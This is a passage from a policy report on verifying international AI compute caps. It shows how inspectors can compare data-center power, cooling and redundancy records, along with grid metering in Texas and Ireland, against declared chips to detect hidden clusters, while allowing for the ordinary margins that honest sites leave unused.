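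Some proposals also limit how fast a cluster can compute. Miotti and colleagues would prohibit clusters above 10^19 operations a second, and Aguirre would set the limit at 10^20. The 42,000 hidden chips have a peak rate of 4.2 × 10^19, so they would break Miotti and colleagues' limit as soon as they started, two years before they reached the training cap in the same proposal. About 10,000 H100s, drawing 14 MW, would reach the 10^19 limit.

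The answer depends partly on whether an inspector subtracts the declared chips' peak or average load. Epoch AI puts the average consumption of large AI data centers at 60 to 80% of capacity. An inspector who subtracted the average would leave out 8 to 17 MW that the site needs at times, and would overestimate the number of additional chips the equipment could support by 6,000 to 12,000.

The estimate also depends on how peak power is defined. Ardestani and colleagues add up the maximum power of every component in one of Meta's newer racks, which hold 36 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, and get 72 kW. They budget only 49 kW because the components do not all peak together. An operator who wanted to explain a surplus could cite the 72 kW figure and claim almost 50% more power than the racks would use. Baker and colleagues' rule for compute accounting, which is to assume efficient use, would also suit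 this case. Inspectors would assume that the racks draw the budgeted load unless measurements show more.

The last choice is the power limit, which operators can set to cap how much each chip draws. Lowering it reduces performance by a smaller percentage than power. In Meta's simulations, lowering the limit on a GB200 from 1,200 to 1,000 W cut the chip's power by 17% and its performance by 5%. Ardestani and colleagues calculate that a 150 MW site has room for 74,000 GB200s at 1,200 W but 86,000 at 960 W. Inspectors who work from the chip's maximum rating could therefore miss room for 12,000 chips at a site that seems to have no surplus. They need to know the operator's power limits and check that they don't change.

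Scher and Thiergart warn that power accounting becomes difficult when a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and other equipment. Checks on deliveries have the same problem. A civilian cloud site may hold many kinds of server, and its operator can estimate their combined peak power at anything within a wide range. An error of 5 MW in that estimate would matter if the surplus were 8 MW, but not if it were 58 MW.

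### Redundancy

If the 100 MW is the combined rating of all the UPS units rather than their firm capacity, and the operator has a 2N design with two complete sets, firm capacity is 50 MW. The declared chips use 42 MW, which leaves 8 MW, enough for 6,000 H100s. If the 50 MW also had to supply the cooling, a 20% overhead would eliminate this surplus.

The same delivery can therefore support 42,000 extra chips or none. Even the smaller surplus is a concern, because 6,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in under six days, though they would need 15 years to reach 10^27.

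Most designs fall between a full duplicate and no reserve. FacilitiesNet, a trade publication for building managers, lists three ways to protect a load of 100 units against the failure of one component: two components of 100 (200 installed), three of 50 (150 installed) or eleven of 10 (110 installed). More and smaller components waste less capacity, but they also create more ways for the system to fail, and the publication gives five or six components as the traditional limit. If inspectors know only that 100 MW has arrived, firm capacity is between 50 MW, for a full duplicate, and 83 MW, for six units with one in reserve. The operator who declares 30,000 H100s could therefore support between 6,000 and 30,000 more.

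An operator might also use different levels of redundancy for different systems. MEP Academy's *Data Center Redundancy Explained* describes a cooling system that needs three chillers and has a fourth in reserve. If a site combined that with duplicate UPS units, its records would show twice the UPS capacity that the load needs but only a third more cooling. The mismatch would have an innocent explanation, but it would still be useful to inspectors, because the site could not cool a cluster that used the full capacity of both sets of UPS units.

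Inspectors can check whether equipment is redundant using the single-line diagram, the engineering drawing of every transformer, breaker and circuit on the site. In a 2N design, which duplicates the full system, two separate paths lead to each rack, and either can carry the full load. If the racks on one path have no connection to the other, the second path adds capacity instead of backup. Inspectors can also meter the site's total load. A site with two 50 MW sets of equipment no longer has a full duplicate once that load passes 50 MW.

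Permits for backup generators may also help. Enchanted Rock, which sells backup power, points out in *Why N+1 Beats 2N in the Race for Reliable Power* that a 2N design often doubles the emissions a site could produce on paper, which can push it into a stricter class of air permit. The company is arguing for N+1 systems, but its point about permits is easy to check. An operator who claims 2N generators should have a permit for all of them. An operator who claims 2N only for UPS units will not have permits for a doubled set of generators, so a missing permit is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that the operator lied.

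### Other innocent explanations

Surplus power and cooling equipment may be meant for a planned expansion, since operators often have to order infrastructure before they can order chips. Meta makes its power plans 6 to 12 months before a new chip becomes available, and starts deploying the network and cooling equipment in that period. Shortages are another reason to order early. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) cites a report by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that grid transformers were in significant shortfall in August 2025. An honest operator should be able to produce a phased construction plan, an application for a larger grid connection, and chip orders or customer contracts with delivery dates. Inspectors can also visit the halls meant for the expansion, which should be empty. This explanation becomes less plausible over time, and a surplus that still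 has no chips three years after delivery is worth re-examining.

An operator might cite a hot climate to explain surplus equipment, because chillers remove less heat on hot days and use more power doing it. Meta found that in summer the cooling and other mechanical equipment on one switchboard briefly drew more power than planners had allowed. Inspectors can check this claim against local weather records, the chiller manufacturer's capacity tables and the designer's cooling calculation. Heat may justify additional chillers, and larger transformers to run them, but not additional UPS units or rack circuits that feed only the IT equipment. In the example, the surplus is in the UPS units, so the climate explains none of it. Even at the upper end of Epoch AI's range, the cooling and other overhead for 42 MW of IT load would be 21 MW.

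An operator could explain the extra capacity as room for denser chips in the future, which is harder to dismiss. Meta budgets 17.7 kW for a rack of H100s and 49.6 kW for a rack of GB200s. Thirty thousand H100s fill 1,875 racks. If the operator plans to replace them with the same number of GB200 racks, those racks alone will need 93 MW, so a 100 MW site is about the right size. Inspectors could ask for the agreement to buy the newer chips, the floor-loading drawings and the design of the liquid-cooling pipes, all of which an operator with a serious plan will have.

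But the planned expansion matters under an agreement that limits computing. The new racks would hold 67,500 GB200s. Ardestani and colleagues rate each as equal to 2.4 H100s in training, so the site would have more than five times its declared computing capacity. Inspectors could accept the explanation, record the planned increase, and seal the breakers of the unused circuits until the operator declares the new chips.

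A violator can also get more computing power from the same surplus by using newer chips. Few new sites would install H100s. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that, on Epoch AI's estimates, the H100 had fallen below 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue. At Meta's figures for the GB200, 58 MW supports the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s instead of 42,000. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. At that projected ratio, 58 MW would support about 133,000 H100-equivalents, which would reach 10^27 FLOP in about eight months, while 42,000 H100s would take more than two years. Inspectors who always convert at the H100's rate will underestimate a violator who can get new chips, though that rate may be about right for one who depends on chips smuggled years earlier.

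### Which equipment reveals the most

Inspectors can get better evidence of an AI cluster from equipment close to the chips, and a better measure of a site's size from equipment close to the grid. The table ranks five kinds of equipment by how strongly an unexplained delivery suggests AI. The quantities are what 42,000 more H100s would need, assuming 400-ton chillers and Meta's ratings for switchboards and panels.

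| Rank | Equipment | Quantity | Other common buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-density rack power | 2,625 racks, about 300 panels | Some scientific computing centers |
| 2 | Liquid-cooling units | None, if the H100s are air-cooled | Scientific computing centers |
| 3 | Chillers | 42 | Hospitals, hotels, offices |
| 4 | Switchgear | 22 main switchboards | Factories, any large building |
| 5 | Transformers | 2 of 75 MVA | Utilities, factories |

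Rack power equipment ranks highest because few other uses need so much electricity in so little space. If a cloud site declares ordinary servers but buys racks rated at 50 kW, inspectors would have reason to ask why. Racks are also harder to hide than two transformers because there are so many of them, which means more people handle them and there are more invoices. This evidence is weaker for older chips, which need less power. A violator can spread H100s over more racks at lower power, though this takes more floor space and longer cables.

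Liquid-cooling units are almost as clear a sign of dense computing. Ardestani and colleagues state that the GB200, which draws up to 1.2 kW per chip, needs liquid cooling. In Meta's design, each rack of GB200s has two cooling racks beside it, so using the 58 MW for GB200s would take about 930 chip racks and 1,860 cooling racks. Inspectors can learn little from the absence of such units, because, as Scher and Thiergart note, some H100s are air-cooled.

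Inspectors can use a site's chillers to get a good estimate of how much heat it can remove, but a single diverted chiller would attract little attention. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that air-cooled chillers of the kind used at 1 MW sites also serve hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices. Larger cooling plants stand out more. Koopmanschap and Barten report that cooling towers and water-cooled chillers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, so an order for them implies a load of at least that size somewhere.

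Switchgear and transformers are the best starting point for the calculation because a site needs few of them and each has a rating plate, though inspectors can learn almost nothing from them about what the electricity is for. Switchgear is more useful than transformers for finding a hidden room, since every breaker feeds a particular circuit that inspectors can follow.

The MIRI draft comes closest to covering the highest-ranked items. Scher and colleagues propose that national authorities collect several years of sales records from chip makers and from companies that sell servers and racks, such as Dell and Supermicro. Authorities could ask the same companies for the power rating and cooling type of each rack sold. Records for chillers, switchgear and transformers would have to come from other industries, which sell mostly to customers unconnected with AI.

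## How much of their rated capacity working data centers use

Legitimate data centers rarely use all the power they are built for, so inspectors need to know how much normally goes unused before they treat unused capacity as a sign of cheating. A few operators and laboratories have published figures for their own equipment. The unused share ranges from about 3% to 27%, depending on the work the equipment was doing, the rating used for comparison, and whether the figure was measured, planned or simulated.

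### Meta's 150 MW site

Ardestani and colleagues give the most detailed account of a large site, Meta's 150 MW data center. The site has five buildings with four halls each, and each hall has three of the 60 main switchboards. Each main switchboard feeds smaller switchboards, which feed panels of up to 197.5 kW that supply the racks.

For this site, Meta's planners raised the IT load on each switchboard from the traditional 2.5 MW to 2.7 MW and left 0.3 MW for cooling. Across 60 switchboards, this adds 12 MW of IT load, enough for about 8,600 H100s, without any extra switchboards. The IT capacity of a set of equipment therefore depends partly on the operator's planning rule, so inspectors should ask for that rule.

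Designers deliberately give the panels below a main board a higher combined rating than the board itself, a practice called oversubscription. Meta uses rack placement and power management software to keep the racks within the board's limit. As a result, even at an honest site, inspectors would find a larger share of capacity unused at the panels than at the main boards. At the Meta site, the average panel has 26 kW (13% of its rating) that planners have not allotted to any rack, and the average main board has about 160 kW (5%).

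The chips also run below their 1,200 W maximum. Meta planned for 960 W per chip, but after installation, engineers measured a rack's power every three seconds during a benchmark and found they could raise the limit to 1,020 W, which improved performance by 2 to 3%. Across 83,000 chips, the extra 60 W each meant that an honest operator raised the site's possible load by 5 MW through a software setting.

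Ardestani and colleagues define a board's planned headroom as its rating minus the power allotted to the racks it feeds. More than half of the boards have at least 160 kW of headroom, while 13% have less than 50 kW. Because the load is spread unevenly, the operator can't use some of the capacity it has installed. Ardestani and colleagues estimate that this stranded power amounts to 5 to 10% of the site's power.

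Stranded power arises because racks of chips, network switches, storage and cooling equipment need different amounts of power, and floor space, cabling and heat limit where each rack can go. The operator can even out the load by moving some of the supporting racks, but moving the AI chip racks would mean re-laying much of the optical fiber. Chips in a large training run work in step, so engineers can raise the power limit for all of them only as far as the most heavily loaded electrical board allows, which leaves spare capacity on the other boards unused.

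Meta installed about 83,000 GB200s at a site with enough power for 86,000, partly because its network switches could handle only a limited number of connections.

The headroom figures compare rated power with allotted power, not metered power, so they reflect planned use. They are probably close to the real gap during a large training run, because the engineers raised the chips' power limit until a rack's typical draw in the benchmark matched its allotment. The site would draw less when its chips were answering users' queries or idle.

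Inspectors who measure the gap between rated capacity and actual use themselves should prefer sensors on the panels to the racks' own power supplies. Meta's engineers checked the power supplies' readings against those from an oscilloscope and panel sensors, and found that the power supplies consistently overstated the load. An operator could report these readings in good faith and appear to use more of its capacity than it does.

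### Servers that never reach their ratings

Some of the gap between rated and actual power use comes from the servers. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements of a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. Nvidia rates the server at 10.2 kW. While the server trained a language model with 13 billion parameters, its chips were 93% busy on average, and it drew a median of 7.9 kW and a maximum of 8.4 kW. In a stress test designed to load the processors and memory as heavily as possible, it drew at most 8.5 kW.

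Power draw also depended on the workload. A server training an image classifier on 512 images at a time drew a median of 4.7 kW. Training the same classifier on 4,096 images at a time drew 6.3 kW. An idle server drew 1.9 kW.

The gap grows when designers size other equipment by the server's rating. Brookhaven supplies 70 kW to racks that hold five of these servers. Their combined rating is 51 kW, which leaves a planned margin of 27%. At the highest draw that Latif and colleagues measured, five servers would use about 42 kW, or 61% of the supply. A sixth would bring the total to 51 kW, the load the designers had planned for five, so Latif and colleagues conclude that the racks could take another server without losing any of their intended redundancy.

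A single server is a small sample, and training spread over many servers might use power differently. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combines the Brookhaven data with published benchmark results from the cloud company Sustainable Metal Cloud, including runs on up to 64 servers. The highest reading from any server was 8.76 kW, or 86% of the rating, and even the most demanding runs averaged no more than 76%. Estimates of a training run's average power were off by 27 to 37% when based on the rating, and by about 11% when they came from a statistical model based on the amount of computation.

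The operator in the earlier example declares 30,000 H100s, which fill 3,750 servers. Those servers are rated to draw up to 38 MW, but at the highest measured reading they would draw 33 MW. An inspector who relied on the rating would overlook enough power for about 3,900 more H100s. Meta already budgets about 1.1 kW of rack power per H100, which agrees with the measurements, so inspectors can expect the better operators to have made this correction themselves.

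### Training and inference in production

Measurements of whole clusters show less unused power than the server tests do, at least for training. *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2024) reports that training in Microsoft's production clusters left about 3% of the power budget free at peak, while inference (answering users' queries) left about 21%.

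The difference depends on whether the chips reach peak power at the same time. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute and exchange data in unison, so their peaks coincide. In inference, reading a user's prompt takes intense computation and writing the answer takes much less. Servers do these at different moments, so a single server may come close to its maximum while the cluster does not. With 100 MW of capacity, a 3% gap would support about 2,200 H100s and a 21% gap about 15,000. An operator who declares an inference site therefore has an honest explanation for a much larger gap than one who declares a training site.

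The 3% surplus is smaller than that of servers that never pass 86% of their rating, probably largely because the two studies use different baselines. Latif and colleagues compare power draw with the manufacturer's rating, while Patel and colleagues compare it with the power the operator has set aside for the cluster. An operator who sets aside only the servers' observed peak draw will have almost nothing left over during training, while one who sets aside the full rating will always have a surplus. Another difference is that Patel and colleagues tested an older chip, the A100.

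Operators are trying to use the spare capacity in inference clusters, so the 21% may already be too high for the best sites. Patel and colleagues proposed a system that slows some chips when a cluster nears its power limit, and in simulation it allowed 30% more servers on the same power supply. *TAPAS* (Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later Microsoft study, used temperature and power records to decide where to place jobs and send users' requests. This cut the peak power of a row of racks by 23%, which would make room for up to 40% more capacity. According to *Lit Silicon* (2025), a study of how heat affects chips that work together, data centers have widely adopted oversubscription (installing more servers than the power supply could run at full load), although training leaves less room for it than inference.

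### A simulated 10 MW facility

Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), at the US Department of Energy's National Laboratory of the Rockies, tried to estimate the gap between rated capacity and actual use for a whole facility. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure*, they measured the power use of individual jobs and fed the results into a simulation.

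The researchers recorded processor power every 0.1 seconds on servers with four H100s and two CPUs each, which have a combined rating of 3.52 kW per server. They fine-tuned a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained an image generator, and answered prompts with a language model. When the image generator trained on 16 servers, their load swung between about 12 and 48 kW, against a combined rating of 56 kW. A server answering prompts leveled off at about 2.8 kW, or 80% of its rating, even as more prompts arrived.

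In a test that solved large systems of equations, each H100 drew 696 W of its rated 700 W. The unused part of the Brookhaven server's rating therefore probably belongs to its fans, memory, network cards and ordinary processors, which account for almost half of that rating.

The simulation covered a 10 MW data center with about 2,840 such servers over a year, in one-minute steps. The researchers took the power use of each job from their own measurements and the pattern of job submissions mainly from the Shanghai AI Lab. They ran it four times, with an average of 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the servers busy. In the three busier runs, every server was in use at times, yet the facility never drew more than about 7.3 MW. A simulated 1 MW inference site peaked at 0.80 MW.

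Inspectors should not treat 73% as a ceiling for an honest site, because the figure depends on which jobs the researchers measured. They adapted the language model using a benchmark's default setting of one training example per chip at a time, and no job ran close to the servers' rating for long. The Brookhaven results show that larger batches can raise a server's power draw by a third, so a site full of well-tuned training runs should come much closer to its rating. The simulation also leaves out cooling and distribution losses.

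The table lists the share of power that each study found unused at peak.

| Study | Equipment | Compared with | Unused at peak | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latif and colleagues | 1 server, training | Server rating | 18% | Measured |
| Newkirk and colleagues | Up to 64 servers, training | Server rating | 14% | Measured |
| Patel and colleagues | Clusters, training | Power budget | 3% | Measured |
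| Patel and colleagues | Clusters, inference | Power budget | 21% | Measured |
| Ardestani and colleagues | 60 main switchboards | Board rating | 5 to 10% | Planned |
| Vercellino and colleagues | 10 MW site, mixed jobs | Processor ratings | 27% | Simulated |
| Vercellino and colleagues | 1 MW site, inference | Processor ratings | 20% | Simulated |

### What an honest margin could hide

If a violator ran an undeclared cluster entirely on the power that an honest site leaves unused, the upper end of the Meta estimate, 10% of 150 MW, would provide 15 MW, enough for about 10,800 H100s. At 35% utilization, these chips would pass 10^24 FLOP in about three days, 10^25 in a month and 10^26 in about ten months, but would need more than eight years to reach 10^27. The cluster would also slightly exceed Miotti and colleagues' limit on a cluster's speed. At the lower end of the estimate, 5%, there would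 be half as many chips and each run would take twice as long.

Newer chips would shorten these times. The same 10% would support about 8,600 GB200s, which Meta rates as equal to about 20,600 H100s in training. They would reach 10^26 FLOP in just over five months.

Even without undeclared training, the gap between rated capacity and actual load at this one site is up to 30 times the 0.5 MW that a violator needs to pass 10^24 FLOP within three months. Comparing ratings with load therefore can't rule out a violation of the lower caps.

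These estimates assume that the violator could collect all the unused power in one place, which would be difficult. The average headroom of 160 kW per board would support about 115 H100s, which comes to 345 per hall and 1,400 per building. A hidden room with 10,800 chips would need cables from boards in several buildings. The violator could instead spread the chips among the declared racks, where inspectors counting chips would be more likely to find them.

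Inspectors can ask for the spare capacity on each main board rather than a total for the site. At the Meta site, the spare capacity is spread thinly across many boards. If another operator reported a similar total but had most of it on a few boards feeding the same part of a building, the usual explanation for stranded power would not account for it, and inspectors could trace the cables from those boards.

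### The cost in reliability

Operators keep a margin because both the load and the capacity can change suddenly. Meta found that summer heat can push the cooling load on a switchboard above its allowance. A main switchboard may trip within a minute at a 15% overload. Each one at the Meta site supplies about 1,400 GB200s, so a trip would interrupt any training run that used them.

Meta uses a control system called Dimmer to keep power devices from overloading. It reads the load on each device every second, averages the readings over seven seconds, and lowers the chips' power limits when the average nears 97% of the device's rating. On a main board with average headroom, the racks' total allotment is 2.84 MW, and 97% of the board's rating is 2.91 MW. If the declared racks drew their full allotment, the board could carry only about 70 kW of undeclared load before Dimmer began slowing chips.

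With average boards across the site, that makes about 4 MW, or enough for 3,000 H100s. That many chips would pass 10^24 FLOP in 11 days but would need three years to reach 10^26. For a violator who doesn't want to slow the declared work, 3,000 chips is a better estimate than 10,800, although more power would be available whenever the declared racks drew less than their allotment.

A violator who went further would lose performance. In one experiment, Meta's engineers lowered a panel's power limit by 22% and ran a demanding job on some of its servers for one minute. Dimmer cut the power limits of chips running less important jobs to the minimum and kept them there for six minutes after the demanding job ended. Slowing some chips in a large training run delays the others, because every chip waits for the slowest one. Inspectors could also examine any logs the operator keeps of these events.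 If a panel's chips slowed down more often while the declared work stayed the same, the panel might be carrying another load.

Using the reserve equipment carries a greater risk. Stojkovic and colleagues describe a common cloud design in which four UPS units share the load and any three can supply the site's essential needs. If one unit fails, the site's capacity falls to 75%, so a site that was using the full capacity of all four has to shed a quarter of its load almost at once. According to Patel and colleagues, operators have about 10 seconds to reduce the load, but the remote controls on AI servers can take up to 40 seconds. A separate emergency brake works within 5 seconds, but it slows the chips almost to a halt.

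These drawbacks probably deter honest operators more than violators. A cloud company has promised customers reliable service and can't easily shut down their work. Someone running a secret cluster could shut it down first in an emergency and lose only the training progress since the model was last saved.

### Sites outside these studies

Companies have published figures for few sites, and they chose what to release. Meta withheld the power use of several rack components as confidential. Microsoft's researchers reported their results as a share of the maximum power draw, so outsiders can't convert them into megawatts. Inspectors with legal access could ask for the original records.

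The companies that publish usage data are also trying hardest to close the gap between rated capacity and actual use. Ardestani and colleagues describe electricity as scarcer than AI chips and treat unused power as lost computing. Their work on chip limits and power control raised the site's total output by about 14%. The 5 to 10% of capacity left unused at Meta is therefore probably near the low end for an honest operator, and inspectors who applied that standard everywhere would accuse many honest sites.

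Government and company data centers may leave far more of their capacity unused. Their operators may care more about avoiding outages than about fitting in the most chips, and may have ordered equipment for growth that never came. For example, the rack at Brookhaven, a government laboratory, would use 61% of its supply at the highest measured load, though it is only one type of rack. *GPU power management is a work in progress* (Smolaks, 2025), an analysis for the Uptime Institute, which researches and certifies data centers, finds that AI servers, like ordinary company computers, have low infrastructure utilization and high idle power. Large cloud sites with ordinary servers may be closer to Meta, since Patel and colleagues report that most of them already oversubscribe their power.

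The simulation by Vercellino and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much power a lightly used site draws. With 20% of its servers busy on average, the 10 MW facility drew an average of 2.4 MW and peaked at 6.1 MW. That left almost 4 MW free all year, enough to power about 2,800 H100s. None of these studies measured a whole working government or company site, so inspectors can't yet tell whether a gap of that size is normal for one.

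## What grid, utility and regulatory records show about ordinary overbuilding

Grid operators meter each data center's total power draw and know how much it is permitted to draw. Their records from Texas and Ireland suggest that ordinary sites often peak at less than half their permitted draw. The same records give a rough estimate of how often a test for surplus capacity would flag an honest operator.

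### Contracted capacity and the load on the meters

The most detailed records come from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages the state's main power grid. *Predicting the Unpredictable*, by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues, uses ERCOT's meter readings for 54 data centers to forecast demand. These were 28 cloud sites and six AI sites run by very large operators, seven colocation sites (which rent space to other companies) and 13 cryptocurrency mines.

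At sites with at least four and a half years of operation, the highest load to date rose for the first one or two years and then leveled off, on average, between 40 and 50% of the load that ERCOT or the local utility had authorized. Typical daily peaks were much lower. They averaged about 20% of the authorized load for the first 1,000 days and rose to 30% after five and a half years.

Redundancy probably explains little of this gap, because spare equipment doesn't add to the load that a grid connection has to carry. Suppose an operator expects a peak of 50 MW and chooses a 2N design, which needs a 50 MW connection and 100 MW of transformers. If the load peaks at only 25 MW, an inspector who compares the metered peak with the transformers' ratings will find four times as much capacity as load, even though the operator has done nothing wrong.

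These figures are a limited guide to AI sites. Any site with four and a half years of readings opened by early 2021, before the boom in large language models. The averages also mix cloud sites with cryptocurrency mines. Some operators may have secured a connection without yet installing equipment to match, so part of the unused share may be only permission to draw power. Rosenberg and colleagues apply the same percentages to installed capacity when they forecast future load, but they did not measure the equipment at the 54 sites.

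A site built for AI training should run much closer to its limit. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* sizes a model site for the servers' maximum draw, multiplied by a PUE that the site would exceed only 1% of the time, plus 5% for contingencies. The servers in the model average 86% of that maximum, so such a site would use most of its capacity whenever it was training. The rule comes from a model rather than a survey of what companies build, but it suggests that inspectors should ask more questions about a declared training site that peaks at 45% of its connection than about a cloud site with the same peak.

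ERCOT's totals for all large electricity users show a similar gap, although they include sites that are not yet running. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) compares the load approved for connection by ERCOT with the sum of each site's highest load in one month. The slides date the readings to March 2025, which is probably a mistake, since the presentation is from March 2026. ERCOT's *LLI Queue Status Update* (2024) instead uses each site's highest load ever, which makes sites appear to use more of their approved load. The drop from 60% to 43% in the table is therefore partly due to the change of method.

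| Records | Authorized | Highest load | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, all large users, 2024 | 5,496 MW | 3,282 MW | 60% |
| Texas, all large users, 2026 | 9,042 MW | 3,883 MW | 43% |
| Texas, data centers with 4.5 years of readings | Not published | Not published | 40 to 50% |

The Irish evidence is weaker. Data Center Dynamics' *Ireland's data centers currently only using 25 percent of energy allotted* describes another trade publication's analysis, which compared the capacity allotted to data centers with their metered electricity use. More than three-quarters of the capacity was unused. The article is several years old and appeared while the industry was disputing a near-freeze on new connections around Dublin, so data center companies had an interest in showing that the grid had room. If the analysis used average consumption, its result is closer to the daily figures from Texas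 than to the 40 to 50% that Texas sites reach at their busiest.

### Sites that fill slowly

Some sites take power long before they do any computing. Rosenberg and colleagues counted the days between a site's first recorded load and the start of its computing, which they identified from graphs of the load. Half of the cloud sites took more than 88 days, a quarter more than 446, and a tenth more than 1,042 (almost three years). Of the six AI sites, at least half started computing immediately, but the slowest took about two years.

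An inspector who finds a new cloud site with live transformers and almost no load should therefore expect an innocent explanation. Few legitimate sites would still be nearly idle after three years, so reaching that age in that state is a reason to look again. But a fixed grace period would also help a violator, because the hidden cluster in the earlier example could exceed the lower caps within days. Inspectors therefore can't leave new sites alone until the load has settled.

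Equipment can also outlast the project it was bought for. Rosenberg and colleagues note that several owners of cryptocurrency mines in Texas have begun converting them into cloud data centers. A converted site may already have transformers and switchgear from its years as a mine, and the new project's purchase orders would not list them. Inspectors who relied on recent deliveries would underestimate what such a site could run, so they need to count the equipment already there when a state first declares it.

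### Requests for power that nobody may use

An operator with surplus equipment might show inspectors an application for a larger grid connection as proof that it plans to expand, but Texas records show that such applications are weak evidence. According to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* (2025), requests from large users grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW in November 2025. By August 2026, the queue had passed 474 GW, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, while the record peak demand for the whole Texas grid was a little over 90 GW. About 90% of the more than 1,800 projects in the queue were data centers.

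Developers have good reasons to request power early and to request more than they need. Transformers are scarce, and in some parts of the United States a grid connection takes more than five years. Some developers apply for the same project in more than one place. A 2025 Texas law requires developers to disclose such duplicates, according to *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) in the trade magazine *POWER*. Rosenberg and colleagues could not remove duplicates from their data for other states and warn that these may have distorted their forecast. Many of the largest requests in Texas also lacked any details that would let outsiders identify the project.

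ERCOT's own forecast had the same problem. Its standard method, which starts from figures supplied by local utilities, produced a potential peak of about 368 GW in 2032. Few of the companies and officials involved thought this credible (ERCOT, 2026). ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered regulators two corrections. One would have measured the share of computing projects due to start by March 2026 that had started. That rate would be very useful to inspectors because it shows how often honest plans come true. The regulators chose the other correction, which counts only projects that have passed ERCOT's checks.

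On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centers waiting to connect to the ERCOT grid. That day, ERCOT stopped approving new connections for data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update* describes the audit's two parts. For projects of at least 75 MW that want a place in ERCOT's next grid study, ERCOT checks the developers' claims that they are ready to build. For computing projects of at least 25 MW that have not yet connected, it collects information on power, water, ownership and public subsidies. ERCOT can drop a project from the study if the developer made a materially false claim or didn't answer in time.

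Proof of readiness means documents such as a lease or deed and permits, according to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026). ERCOT provisionally sorted the requests in September, before finishing these checks. It put 66.4 GW in its most advanced group and 127.9 GW in a group for further study, and it excluded 373 projects totaling 302.2 GW, or 61% of the power requested. The excluded projects are not necessarily fake, since ERCOT leaves out early-stage projects and may study them later. Some of the accepted projects may also never be built.

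Texas has begun to put a price on large requests. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that most developers had to put up $50,000 of financial security per MW by July 24 to enter the study. State officials have also proposed a standard contract that would base a customer's minimum bill on its contracted peak, so an operator would pay for reserved capacity it didn't use. Neither source estimates how much these charges have shrunk the queue. In Ohio, which has also had a dispute over a special tariff for data centers, manufacturers complained that the utility AEP was still inflating data center demand after halving its forecast, according to an article that Rosenberg and colleagues cite.

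Charges like these could help inspectors by giving honest operators a reason to ask for less, which would make the remaining gaps more unusual. But they would hardly deter a violator. At $50,000 per MW, connecting the earlier example's 58 MW surplus and its cooling would require less than $4 million of security, a tiny sum beside the cost of 42,000 AI chips. Inspectors should give more weight to paid security, signed leases and dated chip orders than to an application, but a state-backed violator could afford all of them.

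### AI data centers built ahead of demand in China

China's government has pushed local authorities and companies to build computing capacity, which could leave many honest sites partly empty. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) identifies 207 AI data centers with Chinese owners, of which 106 were operating and 101 had only been announced. Strider is a private intelligence company, and SCSP is a US policy group that campaigns for American technological leadership. They found capacity figures for 184 of the sites, totaling more than 750 exaFLOPS (750 × 10^18 operations a second), compared with the government's 2025 target of 105 exaFLOPS for AI computing. If the Chinese figures count operations the same way as the H100's rating, 750 exaFLOPS equals about 750,000 H100s.

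These totals combine working and planned sites, so they don't measure how much capacity is idle. Some local governments subsidize renting computing power. Shanghai, for example, offers companies a 10% subsidy for renting local computing power to train large models. Such subsidies could be a sign of unsold capacity, but they could equally be meant to help small developers.

A half-empty AI data center would be harder to judge than a half-empty cloud site because its operator would already have installed and declared the high-density racks and liquid cooling that inspectors would otherwise treat as the best clues to an AI cluster. A violator could install undeclared chips there without ordering any surplus equipment. Inspectors would do better to seal the unused circuits and check the seals than to study purchase records.

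### What operators already have to report

The Texas audit is a useful test of mandatory reporting, because operators who refuse can lose their place on the grid. The state had earlier struggled to collect data on water use. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that this time developers answered for 95% of the projects. The response rate doesn't show that the answers were accurate, and ERCOT had not yet presented its findings when KEDT published the article on December 3.

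The survey covers subsidies, on-site power, electricity and water use, cooling technology, effects on the local community, and ownership. None of these headings includes the number or type of chips, the ratings of transformers and switchboards, or the amount of redundancy. The cooling questions may be limited to the type of system. The survey also leaves out data centers that already have power, which are the sites where an undeclared cluster could be running.

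Inspectors could learn more from the standard contract that Texas officials have proposed. Customers would state a contracted peak and disclose their energy and water use, and officials could audit them. Together with meter readings, the contract would give inspectors the power capacity and the load, two of the three quantities they need to compare. They would still need the list of computing equipment and the delivery records from another source.

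A government can find data centers in ordinary billing records, as Ireland has done. Its Central Statistics Office (CSO) used its legal powers to obtain data on the country's 2.6 million electricity meters, then searched the data for data centers. It could not rely on a single customer category, because data centers appeared in several tariff groups. The CSO warns that its search can miss new sites at first, when they use little electricity. The search might also miss an undeclared cluster in a building that already uses a lot of power, since it identifies large customers but not what they do with the electricity. Across the European Union, inspectors could also consult the data center database set up under the Energy Efficiency Directive, but they should check whether it records equipment as well as energy.

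Confidentiality would be a bigger obstacle than missing fields. ERCOT promised to keep each company's answers private, then asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish them. By December 3, developers had agreed for only six projects. ERCOT thought some developers were worried about revealing exact locations, and offered to publish only the county. A treaty body would need locations, meter readings and equipment lists, so it would probably have to promise to keep them secret, as ERCOT did at first.

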